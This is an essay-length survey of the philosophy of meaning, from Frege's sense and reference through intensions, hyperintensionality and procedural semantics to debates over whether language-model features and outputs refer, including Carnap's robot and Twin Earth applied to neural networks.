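Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892 with sentences about identity. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both stand for the planet Venus, yet "The evening star is the morning star" was a discovery in astronomy, while "The evening star is the evening star" is trivial. Moschovakis (2014) points out in *Frege's sense and denotation as algorithm and value* that someone can understand both phrases without believing they stand for the same thing. If the meaning of each phrase were just the planet, both sentences would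 mean "Venus is Venus", and nobody could know one without knowing the other.

Frege concluded that each phrase also has a sense, which includes the way it presents the planet. The sense determines the reference, but different senses can determine the same reference. He extended this to whole sentences, taking a sentence's reference to be its truth value and its sense to be the thought it expresses. "1 + 1 = 2" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true, but they express different thoughts, and a child can know the first without knowing the second.

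It may seem odd that all true sentences should have the same reference. Rodrigues (2024), in *Frege on the reference of sentences*, explains it by a difficulty in Frege's earlier work. In 1879, Frege had used one notion, conceptual content, for both jobs. Two names had the same content if they named the same object, and two sentences had the same content if the same conclusions followed from them. By Frege's standards, a sentence that calls one number the successor of a second has the same content as a sentence that calls the second number the predecessor of the first. Rodrigues shows that these rules cannot be kept apart:

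1. Start with "0 = the predecessor of 1".
2. By the rule for sentences, "1 = the successor of 0" has the same content.
3. "The successor of 0" and "the predecessor of 2" both name the number 1. By the rule for names, "1 = the predecessor of 2" has the same content again.
4. By the rule for sentences, so does "2 = the successor of 1".

Further substitutions give every true identity in arithmetic the same content. These sentences have only their truth in common, which Rodrigues takes as support for Frege's later view. Frege never gave this argument explicitly, but it shows why he needed two semantic values instead of the one he had used.

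The distinction also explains Ann's case. Frege held that in indirect speech, a sentence refers to the thought it usually expresses. After "Ann believes that", the sentences "Rex has a heart" and "Rex has a kidney" therefore refer to different thoughts. But Frege never defined senses, and he left the senses of predicates especially unclear. According to Rodrigues, he wrote that a predicate's sense is the way it presents a concept, but did not explain what that would involve.

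### A function from worlds to extensions

Carnap offered a mathematical object that could distinguish many words with the same extension but different meanings. In his 1947 book *Meaning and Necessity*, he used state-descriptions, each of which specifies whether each simple sentence of a language is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives his rule for necessity: "necessarily $A$" holds in a state-description if and only if $A$ holds in every state-description. The logician Richard Montague later built on Carnap's work to develop a semantics for natural languages. In the version that became standard, possible worlds replace state-descriptions, and an expression's intension is a function that gives its extension in each world.

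Two worlds are enough for the heart and kidney predicates. Let $w_1$ be the structure with five animals, and let $w_2$ contain the same animals, except that the hen has no kidney and gets rid of its waste another way.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of "has a heart" | {dog, hen, trout} | {dog, hen, trout} |
| Extension of "has a kidney" | {dog, hen, trout} | {dog, trout} |
| "Whatever has a heart has a kidney" | true | false |
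| "Necessarily, whatever has a heart has a kidney" | false | false |
| "Necessarily, whatever has a heart has a heart" | true | true |

The first two rows are the intensions of the predicates, which are different functions because they agree at $w_1$ but differ at $w_2$. The hen is a counterexample to "whatever has a heart has a kidney" at $w_2$. Because "necessarily" requires truth at both worlds, "necessarily, whatever has a heart has a kidney" is false even at $w_1$, where the two predicates have the same extension. Replacing "kidney" with "heart" gives the sentence in the last row, which is true. The swap changes the truth value at $w_1$ because "necessarily" makes the truth of a sentence at one world depend on extensions at the others.

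Expressions with the same intension can never fail the test after "necessarily", because they have the same extension wherever the rule requires us to look. Descriptions also behave as Frege wanted. "The evening star" picks out whatever shines brightest in the western sky after sunset, and in some possible world that is not what shines brightest before dawn. (Permuting the objects in each world would leave all the truth values in the table unchanged, so intensions still don't settle which animals the words are about.)

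### Where intensions fail

A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. "Triangular" and "trilateral" therefore have the same extension in every possible world, which means they have the same intension. But someone who has counted the corners of a tile can believe that it is triangular without having thought about its sides, so swapping the two words after "believes that" can change a sentence's truth value. Contexts like this are called hyperintensional. The philosopher Max Cresswell introduced the term in 1975 for positions where swapping logically equivalent expressions can change the truth value. Philosophers now apply it to any context that distinguishes between expressions with the same intension.

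Mathematics is a larger problem. The intension of a sentence amounts to the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and philosophers usually take mathematical truths to hold in every possible world. On that assumption, "1 + 1 = 2", "there are infinitely many primes" and Fermat's Last Theorem all have the same intension. Yet mathematicians learned something important when Fermat's Last Theorem was proved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) explains, all three sentences would carry no information if learning something meant ruling out possible worlds, because a necessary truth rules out none.

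Belief and knowledge raise the same difficulty. In the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 theory, "Ann knows that $A$" is true if and only if $A$ is true in every world compatible with what Ann knows. If $A$ entails $B$, then $B$ is true in every world where $A$ is true, so Ann knows $B$ whenever she knows $A$. On this theory, everyone knows every logical consequence of what they know. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the basic axioms of arithmetic entail it, then the theory implies that anyone who knows those axioms also knows the conjecture, even though no one has proved it.

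Frege's puzzle returns if we use names instead of descriptions. Saul Kripke argued that a name stands for the same thing in every world where that thing exists. Suppose your neighbour Mike is Jack the Ripper. If "Jack the Ripper" is a name, then "Mike is Jack the Ripper" is true in exactly the same worlds as "Mike is Mike". Carnap's functions therefore cannot distinguish the two sentences, even though only the first gives you a reason to fear Mike.

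### Is the test reliable?

Some philosophers have tried to keep the simpler theory by arguing that these examples mislead us. Robert Stalnaker proposed that someone who fails to believe a mathematical truth has failed to see which proposition the sentence expresses. That works for a student who has misread a formula, but it is much less convincing for a mathematician working on Goldbach's conjecture, who understands "even", "sum" and "prime" and wants to know whether the conjecture is true. Lewis suggested instead that a person can have several separate bodies of belief, and so may hold two premises without putting them together. But people often put the premises together and still can't see a distant consequence.

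Timothy Williamson has a more worrying objection to the test itself. People accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox", but they balk at "Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen". "Vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, but if we trusted the test here, we would have to give them different meanings. Williamson thinks people judge "because" sentences by asking whether the second half would be a good answer to "why?", and a familiar phrase answers that question better than a less familiar one. In his view, theorists who add distinctions to capture such judgements are fitting their theory to bad data.

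The vixen example is a good reason not to infer a difference in meaning from a single failed swap, and it makes many philosophical arguments that depend on "because" look weaker. But Williamson's explanation is a psychological hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics think the evidence is against it. It is also hard to see how the familiarity of a phrase could explain why people went centuries without knowing whether Fermat was right. The dispute continues. In a debate at Oxford in March 2026, Fine said that he had spent twenty years on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, before deciding that intensions were not good enough (*Hyperintensionality*, 2026).

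### Keeping the parts

One way to distinguish more meanings is to record how each one is built. A structured meaning consists of the meanings of an expression's parts, in order. For example, the meaning of "Robin loves Batman" can be the ordered triple ⟨Robin, loving, Batman⟩. Muskens's *Sense and the Computation of Reference* describes a version Lewis proposed in the 1970s, in which the meaning of an expression is a tree. Each point on the tree has a grammatical category and an intension, and the intension of the whole expression is at the root.

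Mathematical truths are then easy to distinguish. The meaning of "1 + 1 = 2" includes the number 1 and addition, while the meaning of "there are infinitely many primes" includes the property of being prime. Lewis also suggested treating "triangular" and "trilateral" this way. One meaning would combine "three" with "angle" and the other "three" with "side", so they would differ even though the combinations have the same intension.

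Structured meanings give little help with words that have no parts. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" are names for the same animal, and if the meaning of each is just that kind of animal, "all woodchucks are whistle-pigs" has the same structured meaning as "all woodchucks are woodchucks". Yet someone who already knows the second could learn the first from a zoologist. The philosopher Scott Soames replies that a person can believe the proposition all along and still assent to only one of the sentences that express it. This separates what people believe from what they are willing to say, but it also means that someone may believe that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs while sincerely denying it.

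Structure can also introduce unwanted distinctions. *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value* considers "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John", which Frege thought had the same sense. If "loves" and "is loved by" name separate basic relations, the two sentences correspond to different triples. Comparing only the triples provides no general way to tell that one relation is the reverse of the other.

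### Adding worlds that could not exist

A second repair keeps Carnap's functions but applies them to impossible worlds as well as possible ones. In an impossible world, some truth of mathematics or logic fails. "Triangular" and "trilateral" can have different extensions at an impossible world that contains a figure with three angles and four sides. Someone who doubts Goldbach's conjecture can have beliefs compatible with a world where it is false, even if no possible world is like that. Mike and Jack the Ripper can be different people at an impossible world, so this method also handles names and single words, which structured meanings did not.

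The price is that the usual rules for logical words no longer hold everywhere. Muskens points out that words like "and" and "not" need not have their ordinary meaning at impossible worlds. An argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out shows why something has to give:

1. Suppose that $C$ and $D$ are different propositions that are true in the same possible worlds.
2. Suppose also that, for any proposition, there is exactly one proposition that is true just when the original is false. Call this its negation.
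3. Since $C$ and $D$ are false in the same cases, they have the same negation.
4. Negating a proposition twice gives back the original. But $C$ and $D$ have the same negation, so negating again can give only one proposition, and $C$ and $D$ are the same after all.

Anyone who wants to distinguish $C$ from $D$ has to reject part of this argument, usually the assumption that a proposition has only one negation. This also applies to anyone who distinguishes them using structured meanings. If "not $C$" has $C$ as a part and "not $D$" has $D$ as a part, they are different propositions that are true in the same cases, and truth conditions alone no longer fully specify the meaning of "not".

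The theorist also has to decide which impossible worlds to include. If there are too few, the theory will miss some differences in meaning. If there is a world for every set of sentences, "it's windy and rainy" will differ in meaning from "it's rainy and windy", and the theory will distinguish sentences by their spelling alone. There may be no single right level between these extremes, because different words need different distinctions. Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is, so "knows" requires a distinction between the two claims. "Because" doesn't require that distinction. If Clark Kent is in New York because he loves the Guggenheim Museum, then Superman is in New York because Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum.

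The reverse happens with "Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim" and "'Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim' is true". Lois knows one if she knows the other, since she understands how truth works. Yet the sentence is true because he loves the museum, while it is false that he loves the museum because he loves the museum. So "knows" and "because" each distinguish some meanings that the other doesn't, and a theory that draws every distinction needed for both words will draw more than either one needs.

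### Meanings as procedures

The rules $f(n) = (n+1)^2$ and $g(n) = n^2 + 2n + 1$ both give the pairs (0, 1), (1, 4), (2, 9) and so on. They are the same function if a function is the set of its pairs, but different functions if a function is a rule for calculating, because $f$ adds once and then squares, while $g$ squares, doubles and adds twice. The logician Alonzo Church called the first conception a function "in extension" and the second a function "in intension". Carnap's intensions are functions in extension in Church's sense, because they pair worlds with sets without specifying how to get from a world to its set.

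Pavel Tichý, Yiannis Moschovakis and Reinhard Muskens, whom Pollard (2015) groups together, all treat a word's sense as a function, understood as a procedure for finding the word's reference. "Triangular" could then mean counting the angles and checking for three, while "trilateral" could mean counting the sides and checking for three. The two procedures always give the same answer, but they take different steps to reach it.

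Moschovakis gives this idea a precise mathematical form. Consider the sentence "everything has a heart or something lives in water", in the structure with five animals. Its sense is an algorithm for finding its truth value:

1. Do steps 2 and 3. If either gives "true", give "true". If both give "false", give "false".
2. Check each animal for membership of $I(H)$. If all five are members, give "true". Otherwise give "false".
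3. Check each animal for membership of $I(W)$. If at least one is a member, give "true". Otherwise give "false".

Here step 2 gives "false" because of the jellyfish, step 3 gives "true" because of the trout, and the sentence is true. The same instructions define an algorithm for an infinite domain, though no machine could carry it out. Moschovakis finds that on this account "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" has the same sense as "$\psi$ and $\varphi$", but "not not $\varphi$" has a more complex sense than "$\varphi$". Some sentences have a sense but no truth value. For example, the algorithm for "this sentence is not true" consists of running the same algorithm and reversing its answer, so it never produces an answer.

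Tichý's version treats meanings as structured procedures, which he called constructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more systematic about opaque contexts than many of its rivals, but its technical machinery has kept most semanticists from using it. In Muskens's version, the rules of meaning form a computer program, and finding a sentence's reference means running a query on that program. The programmer can follow each step from the sentence to the set of worlds where it is true.

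Procedures also raise the question of when two of them are the same, which Muskens calls "a non-trivial problem". Moschovakis has an answer for his formal language. He proves that if the language has finitely many basic symbols, a mechanical method can decide, for any fixed structure, whether two of its expressions have the same sense. This result depends on his definition of an algorithm, and another definition could change which expressions count as having the same sense.

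Basic words with the same extension are harder to tell apart. If a basic predicate has no sense beyond its extension, then checking whether Rex has a heart is the same step as checking whether he has a kidney, because in both cases we look for him in the set {dog, hen, trout}. Moschovakis allows basic words to have complex senses, so the sense of "has a heart" could include a procedure for examining an animal. But his theory only explains how to combine senses that someone has already supplied.

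### Sets can hold more than extensions

Ordinary semantics needn't choose between these repairs. Pollard notes that linguists have felt little urgency about choosing, since most of what they learn about a language can carry over from one theory to another. Muskens gives a possible reason, which is that each theory has a collection of finely distinguished meanings, a collection of coarser values that obey the usual logic, and a function from the first to the second. The function takes a tree to the intension at its root, a set of possible and impossible worlds to the possible worlds in it, and a procedure to the result of running it.

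All of this can be done with sets. Mathematicians define ordered triples and trees as sets, an impossible world is one more element in a set of worlds, and Moschovakis treats algorithms as set-theoretic objects. Although two *sets* with the same members are always identical, two *words* with the same extension can have different values, because model-theoretic semantics doesn't require the set-theoretic values it assigns to expressions to be their extensions. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" could have different procedures as their values in the same structure. To show that model-theoretic semantics misses a distinction in meaning, a critic therefore has to show that no set-theoretic value could capture it, and a failed swap of coextensive words doesn't show that.

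An interpreter of a neural network could likewise label a feature with a function, a structure or a procedure instead of a list of examples. She can already use her texts to draw some hyperintensional distinctions, because "triangular" and "trilateral" are different strings even though the same figures satisfy them. One feature might be active on proofs about angles and another on proofs about sides. She still has to show that the richer label is true of the feature, which is where Quine thought intensions ran into trouble.

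### Quine's objection and Carnap's robot

Two extensions are identical when they have the same members. Quine saw no comparably clear condition for when two intensions are identical. Saying that synonymous predicates have the same intension would not have satisfied him, since he considered explanations of synonymy circular. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, took the objection to be about evidence. Logicians could define intensions precisely in artificial languages, but Quine doubted that anything in the way people speak corresponded to those definitions. Quine wrote that without a definition of synonymy, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

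Carnap imagined two linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. They agree on which actual things Karl calls "Pferd", but one writes "horse" in his dictionary and the other writes "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both entries have the same extension, and the linguists can't use Karl's answers about actual animals to decide between them. On the view Carnap attributed to Quine, they can choose whichever entry they find simpler, and neither is wrong.

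Carnap answered that the linguists should also ask about possible cases. They can describe an animal like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". If he says no, that is evidence for translating the word as "horse". Karl doesn't need to believe that such an animal exists, since people often answer questions about plans, dreams and fairy tales. Carnap added that an extensional view makes it arbitrary to translate "Einhorn" as "unicorn" and "Kobold" as "goblin", and not the other way round, because all four words have an empty extension. He doubted that any linguist would accept the swapped translations.

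On this account, the intension of a predicate for a speaker is the general condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. An intension can be vague. Karl may have no settled view about whether "Mensch" (human being) applies to a creature halfway between a man and a lion, and then the meaning of his word isn't entirely clear even to him.

Carnap's procedure is a good answer to the claim that evidence could never decide between two coextensive meanings, but it is weaker as a definition of synonymy. Karl might refuse to call the horned animal a "Pferd" because of what the word means or because of what he believes about horses, and the procedure doesn't separate the two. The procedure also covers only possible cases. If Karl counted correctly, he would apply "triangular" and "trilateral" to the same figures, so questions about figures give the two words the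 same intension.

Carnap then replaced Karl with a robot. A speaker's willingness to use a word is a disposition, and there are two ways to find out about a disposition. To learn how fast a car can accelerate, one can drive it, or one can study the engine and calculate. In 1955, nobody could do the second with a human brain, but an investigator might have a complete blueprint of a robot. Carnap gave his robot three inputs:

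- organ A, which observes objects
- organ B, which receives descriptions of kinds of object
- organ C, which receives a predicate

The robot is asked whether the predicate at C applies to the object at A, or to anything that fits the description at B, and it answers yes, no or neither. The investigator first calculates from the blueprint which observable properties at A would produce a yes for each predicate. This gives a preliminary interpretation of some of the robot's words. The investigator can then enter descriptions made from those words at B to interpret the rest.

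The investigator can work out how the robot would respond to a unicorn without having one. She can even work out how it would respond to a description of something physically impossible. She cannot suppose that a liquid iron bar at 60 °F is in front of organ A, because such a bar would contradict the laws she uses to calculate how the robot's own iron cogwheels behave. But she can suppose that a card describing one is in organ B, because a punched card breaks no laws. Carnap concluded that studying the robot's structure is more powerful than asking questions, since it can give a general answer and sometimes a complete one.

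Researchers who interpret neural networks have something close to this blueprint, because they can read every weight. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen implements the thought experiment by giving a large language model the definition of a concept and a description of an individual, then asking it to judge whether the individual falls under the concept. This is closer to questioning Karl than to calculating from a blueprint. It also starts with descriptions, whereas Carnap's investigator could interpret the words at B only because she had first connected some of them with objects at organ A, which a network that receives only text doesn't have.

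Carnap used the robot's blueprint only to predict its answers, which was all he needed to find an intension. A robot that counts angles and a robot that counts sides would give the same answers about every figure, but their blueprints would differ. Trained networks can also compute the same function in different ways. If meanings are procedures, a robot's blueprint contains evidence about meaning that its answers alone could not provide.

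## Thought experiments on what fixes reference, for people and for AI systems

Carnap's robot could observe some of the things its words applied to. People use most names, and many other words, without such contact. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, and few people have seen a kidney, but people talk about both. To find out how, philosophers have relied heavily on thought experiments. They describe a speaker, change one fact about him or his surroundings, and ask what his words refer to now.

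### Names without the right descriptions

On one old view, speakers refer to Aristotle by describing him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* sets out a version that the philosopher John Searle published in 1958. One speaker knows that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, another knows him as the most famous philosopher from Stagira, and a third has seen his name on the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Searle's theory, the name means something like a weighted list of such descriptions joined by "or", and it refers to whoever fits them.

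Kripke argued against the description theory in the 1970 lectures that became his book *Naming and Necessity*. Someone may believe only one thing about Einstein, that he invented the atomic bomb. Einstein didn't invent it, but the false belief is still about Einstein. Someone else may know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of many people, and still refer to Cicero. Kripke also imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof of the incompleteness theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. Most people who have heard of Gödel know him only as the person who proved that theorem, so on the description theory they would be talking about Schmidt when they said "Gödel". Kripke thought they would clearly still be talking about Gödel and wrongly crediting him with the proof.

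A speaker can therefore refer to someone without having any description that fits him, and if the speaker's description fits somebody else, the name still refers to the original person. Kripke's alternative was that a chain of communication fixes the reference. Parents name a child, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches someone who may have no idea where he heard it.

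Being at the end of a chain isn't enough to make a speaker refer to whatever is at its start. Kripke noted that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it for the emperor. The chain for "Santa Claus" leads back to a saint, but people no longer use the name to talk about him. Kripke called his proposal a picture rather than a theory because he didn't claim to have found conditions that covered every case.

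### The same inner state on two planets

Kripke's cases show that what a speaker knows may not determine what his names refer to. In a 1975 paper, Putnam argued that nothing else inside the speaker determines it either, at least for words like "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound from H2O. Putnam shortened its long chemical formula to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could analyse the liquid, a man on Earth called Oscar has an exact double on Twin Earth (apart from the water in their bodies). The same things go through their heads when they say "water", but Putnam held that Oscar's word refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ.

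One could object that in 1750 the word "water" applied to both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. That is reasonable for "water", but it doesn't work for names. If Oscar and his double each have a brother called Tom, each means his own brother when he says "Tom".

Putnam added that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the trees apart and he relied on them.

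The Twin Earth case also applies to networks. Suppose the two planets had produced identical texts, and an engineer on each planet trained a network on them with the same settings. The two networks would have identical weights. A feature labeled "water" would be active on the same texts and have the same effects in both. If Putnam is right and these features refer at all, one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ, and no study of the weights could reveal the difference. An interpreter on Earth would get the right answer, but only because she already knew where the texts came from.

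### Four accounts of reference

Philosophers have used cases like these to support and attack several metasemantic theories. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever stress that the cases show how people happen to use words. If we ignored a name's history and applied the name to whoever fitted our descriptions, names would work much as Searle thought. Names, logical words and a network's features might each get their meanings in a different way.

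On a causal account, the word "kidney" in a network's answer refers to kidneys if its use there derives in the right way from the words of people who had dealings with kidneys. Some such connection is easy to find, since people like that wrote some of the training texts. But nobody passed feature 41,207 on to the network the way a speaker passes on a name. The feature would have to refer to whatever caused it, and there are too many candidates. For example, frauds led to trials, trials led to newspaper reports, and training on those reports changed the network's weights. A causal theorist has to explain why the feature refers to the frauds and not the reports.

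Teleosemantics explains reference by function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's 1984 version, a representation likewise has the function of corresponding to something, and that is what it represents. This allows for error, because if a detector's function is to pick out dogs, it makes a mistake when it responds to a fox at dusk.

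An output word could get its function from the linguistic community, from the network's designers or from training. For a feature to represent fraud, training must have kept it *because* it corresponded to fraud. When developers train a network to predict the next token, training keeps a feature only if it improves predictions. A feature that tracked whether a narrator was lying might improve them, since liars' stories continue differently from honest ones, but so might a feature for the word "fraud". Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, in which a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, nearly all of which are flies in its pond. Selection favoured frogs that caught flies, but in that pond it equally favoured frogs that responded to small, dark, moving things, so it is unclear which of these the frog's detector represents.

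Accounts that rely on history also imply, strangely, that two identical systems can differ in whether their words refer. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning struck a swamp and accidentally assembled an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate would greet Davidson's friends and write his essays, but Davidson held that its words would mean nothing, because it had never learned them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses a similar case against theories on which a network's words refer only after further training on human feedback. If the network was already optimal and the further training changed nothing, it would be identical to a network without that training, yet only its words would refer. Søgaard thinks this leads to absurdity, but it may not be so absurd, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history.

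Inferential role theories explain a word's meaning by how people reason with it. On these theories, "and" means conjunction because people who accept two sentences also accept the sentence that joins them with "and", and people who accept the joined sentence accept each part. A network that followed these rules would therefore also mean conjunction by "and". Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electronic gate can follow the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, yet express nothing. One can extend their example, since the gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true" but "or" if low voltage does.

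Words like "kidney" are harder still, because the permutation result shows that relations among sentences are compatible with many choices of referent. An inferential theorist can expand a word's role to include links to perception and action, such as a surgeon's tendency to say "kidney" when she sees one. A feature could have this wider role in a network that used a camera to steer a surgical robot, but in a network that only reads and writes text, its role involves only text.

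Davidson and Lewis, in different ways, tied reference to interpretation. They held that a speaker's words refer to whatever the best overall interpretation of the speaker assigns to them, roughly the interpretation on which the speaker is mostly reasonable and mostly right. Davidson looks for the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of how a speaker gets from perception to action, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that for a network one might use data input and data output instead. This approach applies easily to an output word such as "kidney", since taking it to refer to kidneys makes most of a medical chatbot's answers true. A feature's label would have to be part of the assignment of contents to all the network's features that made the best sense of what the network did. Finding that assignment would take far more evidence than the examples that activate a single feature.

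### Borrowing a name from the training texts

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply Kripke's picture to language models in a 2024 paper that Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss in detail. In one example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her maths teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false. Her claim is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A language model also gets the name from such people. Mandelkern and Linzen write that its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

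This is a good reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's well-known 2020 argument that a network trained only on text cannot intend to refer to things it has had no contact with. Lucy can refer to Peano even though she has had no contact with him.

Kripke's aardvark example creates a difficulty, though, because he required people who pick up a name to *intend* to use it as their source did. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention must be slight even in people, who usually couldn't put it into words. They admit that they see no clear argument that a network can or can't have it. Steffen Koch, in a 2025 paper, says that a network's design can replace the intention. On his view, developers build networks to keep applying words as the training texts did, which secures the continuity that intentions secure in people. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* also does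 without the intention, and proposes that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that a network's names can refer but rejects Koch's explanation. According to the essay, the training texts supply only the probabilities of word sequences, as if someone used philosophy books only to count how often "and" occurs, without caring what the books say. The comparison is unfair because that count discards nearly everything in the books, whereas a network can predict the rest of a text about Peano much better if it keeps information about who did what. The essay also cites ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak evidence because, by that same account, ChatGPT was reproducing published descriptions of such systems.

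The essay itself proposes that reference comes from the designers. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email address, and their bank sends a message there for "SAMUEL". The name refers to one of them because people set up the bank's system to work that way, even though no employee had either in mind. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" displays a truth if the room is at that temperature, because its makers built it to display truths. ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to produce true answers, and they largely succeeded.

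Designers' intentions may well give meaning to answers that nobody foresaw, but they do little to give meaning to features, because nobody designed a feature such as number 41,207. Probes, however, are designed. If a researcher builds a probe to indicate lies, its output means that there is a lie, just as the thermostat's display means that the room is at 70.3 degrees. But a probe that means "lie" may still respond to something other than lies, as a badly made thermostat may respond to humidity.

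### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that reference can depend on facts outside a speaker's head, but they argue that it also requires a kind of intention that language models lack. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. But most people would judge what she said false, so her intention seems to have determined which meaning "bat" had.

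Hattangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence in "he", "tall" and "boot", which means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain. They extend the point to every word. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so it needs a speaker who intends to follow the conventions of one of them.

The intention can be very simple. Sita has one concept for the kind of bat that is an animal and another for the kind that is sports equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal because her animal concept led her to say "bat". Hattangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a language model can't have even an intention this simple. Its tokens are often fragments of words, and training rewards it only for predicting tokens. The same architecture can learn from protein sequences, and nothing in the model's vectors indicates that its data are language. The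 model also encodes "bat" as the same vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That last claim is true only of the vector a token has when it enters the network. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that the network then compares each word with the words around it, so "play" has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". This also weakens an objection to Cappelen and Dever's causal proposal. Hattangadi and Schoubye say that because a network has a single vector for "Muhammad", the name might always refer to the famous boxer, even when the output gives some other Muhammad his credit score.

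The point about protein sequences isn't much stronger. A cell in the auditory nerve doesn't record that its signals come from sounds either, but people can still talk about what they hear.

On Hattangadi and Schoubye's own definition, it seems that experiments could test whether a network has such an intention. One could check whether one internal state occurs with flying bats and another with cricket bats, and whether swapping them changes what the network writes next. If both are true, the network has the two states and the causal connections that the definition requires. We would still need a reason to say that one of these states is about flying bats, but we need the same for Sita's concept, and the definition largely takes that concept's content for granted.

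If chatbots' outputs are meaningless, it seems odd that people learn so much from them. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply with an example adapted from Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out Sita's sentence. The ant has said nothing, but a passer-by may automatically read the trail as English. Hattangadi and Schoubye think people read chatbots' outputs in the same way, and that doing so is often useful. Someone who asks which mammals can fly and gets the answer "a bat" learns something true by assuming that the word stands for the animal.

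But a chatbot's answer, unlike the ant's trail, doesn't form a sentence by accident. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, even though the copier intends nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the text it copies. They add that a network would produce the same outputs if it learned from a community whose sentences looked exactly like English but meant something different. This case is close to Twin Earth, and it shows that the weights don't fix what the words refer to. It doesn't show that the words refer to nothing in either community, just as Putnam's case doesn't show that Oscar and his double are talking about nothing.

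The case for inherited reference is therefore fairly strong when a network uses an ordinary name in a clear context. That case doesn't extend to feature 41,207, because no community used that feature before the network had it.

### Matching English with German

Søgaard holds that chains of communication fix the reference of proper names, while the organisation of a network's internal representations fixes the reference of words like those for colours. His evidence for the second claim includes an experiment in which researchers learn vectors for English words from English text and vectors for German words from German text, without using any translations. The two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, and when a program aligns them, many English words end up near their German translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if networks had learned only how words relate to one another,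 so they must have learned something about reference.

A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the vectors for three words in each language are these distances apart:

| English pair | German pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | Hund, Katze | 2 |
| dog, car | Hund, Auto | 4 |
| cat, car | Katze, Auto | 5 |

Only one way of pairing the words preserves all three distances, and it pairs "dog" with "Hund", "cat" with "Katze" and "car" with "Auto". Someone who knew neither language, and didn't know that any of the words were about animals, could work out this small dictionary from the distances alone. This requires only that no rearrangement of the three points leaves the distances unchanged, meaning that the structure has no automorphism except the identity.

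The similarity between the two clouds' shapes is still remarkable. It probably arises because English and German speakers write about the same kinds of things, so the vectors do carry information about the world. Søgaard distinguishes "weak" reference, to some representation of the world, from "strong" reference, to the world itself. He claims empirical support for at least the weak kind, but two matching sets of word vectors support at most weak reference.

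He also cites work that matches language models with networks trained on images. This is better evidence, because cameras connect an image network with actual dogs. But a researcher who pairs the two networks uses the image network's connection with dogs, and the pairing doesn't show that the language model already had its own.

### Concepts nobody has a word for

An interpreter who labels features in English assumes that people share the network's concepts. Cappelen and Dever imagine a case where this fails. Lifespans are falling in a community and nobody can find out why, so investigators give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. The system identifies one crucial factor and points to some instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a disease that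 nobody has named yet, or a category that no word or combination of words in our language matches.

People might learn the category from examples, as children learn "dog". But Cappelen and Dever allow that perhaps no collection of facts about its extension would reveal its intension. The investigators would then be worse off than Carnap's linguists, who had two translations of "Pferd" to test. The investigators can't state even one candidate, so they don't know which further case to ask about. An interpreter who found a feature active on the patients, the birds and the weather might dismiss it as noise or give it a familiar label that fitted most of the examples.

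Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to cope, one of which is for people to look for a concept of their own with a similar function. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in content, but someone who treated one as the other would usually manage.

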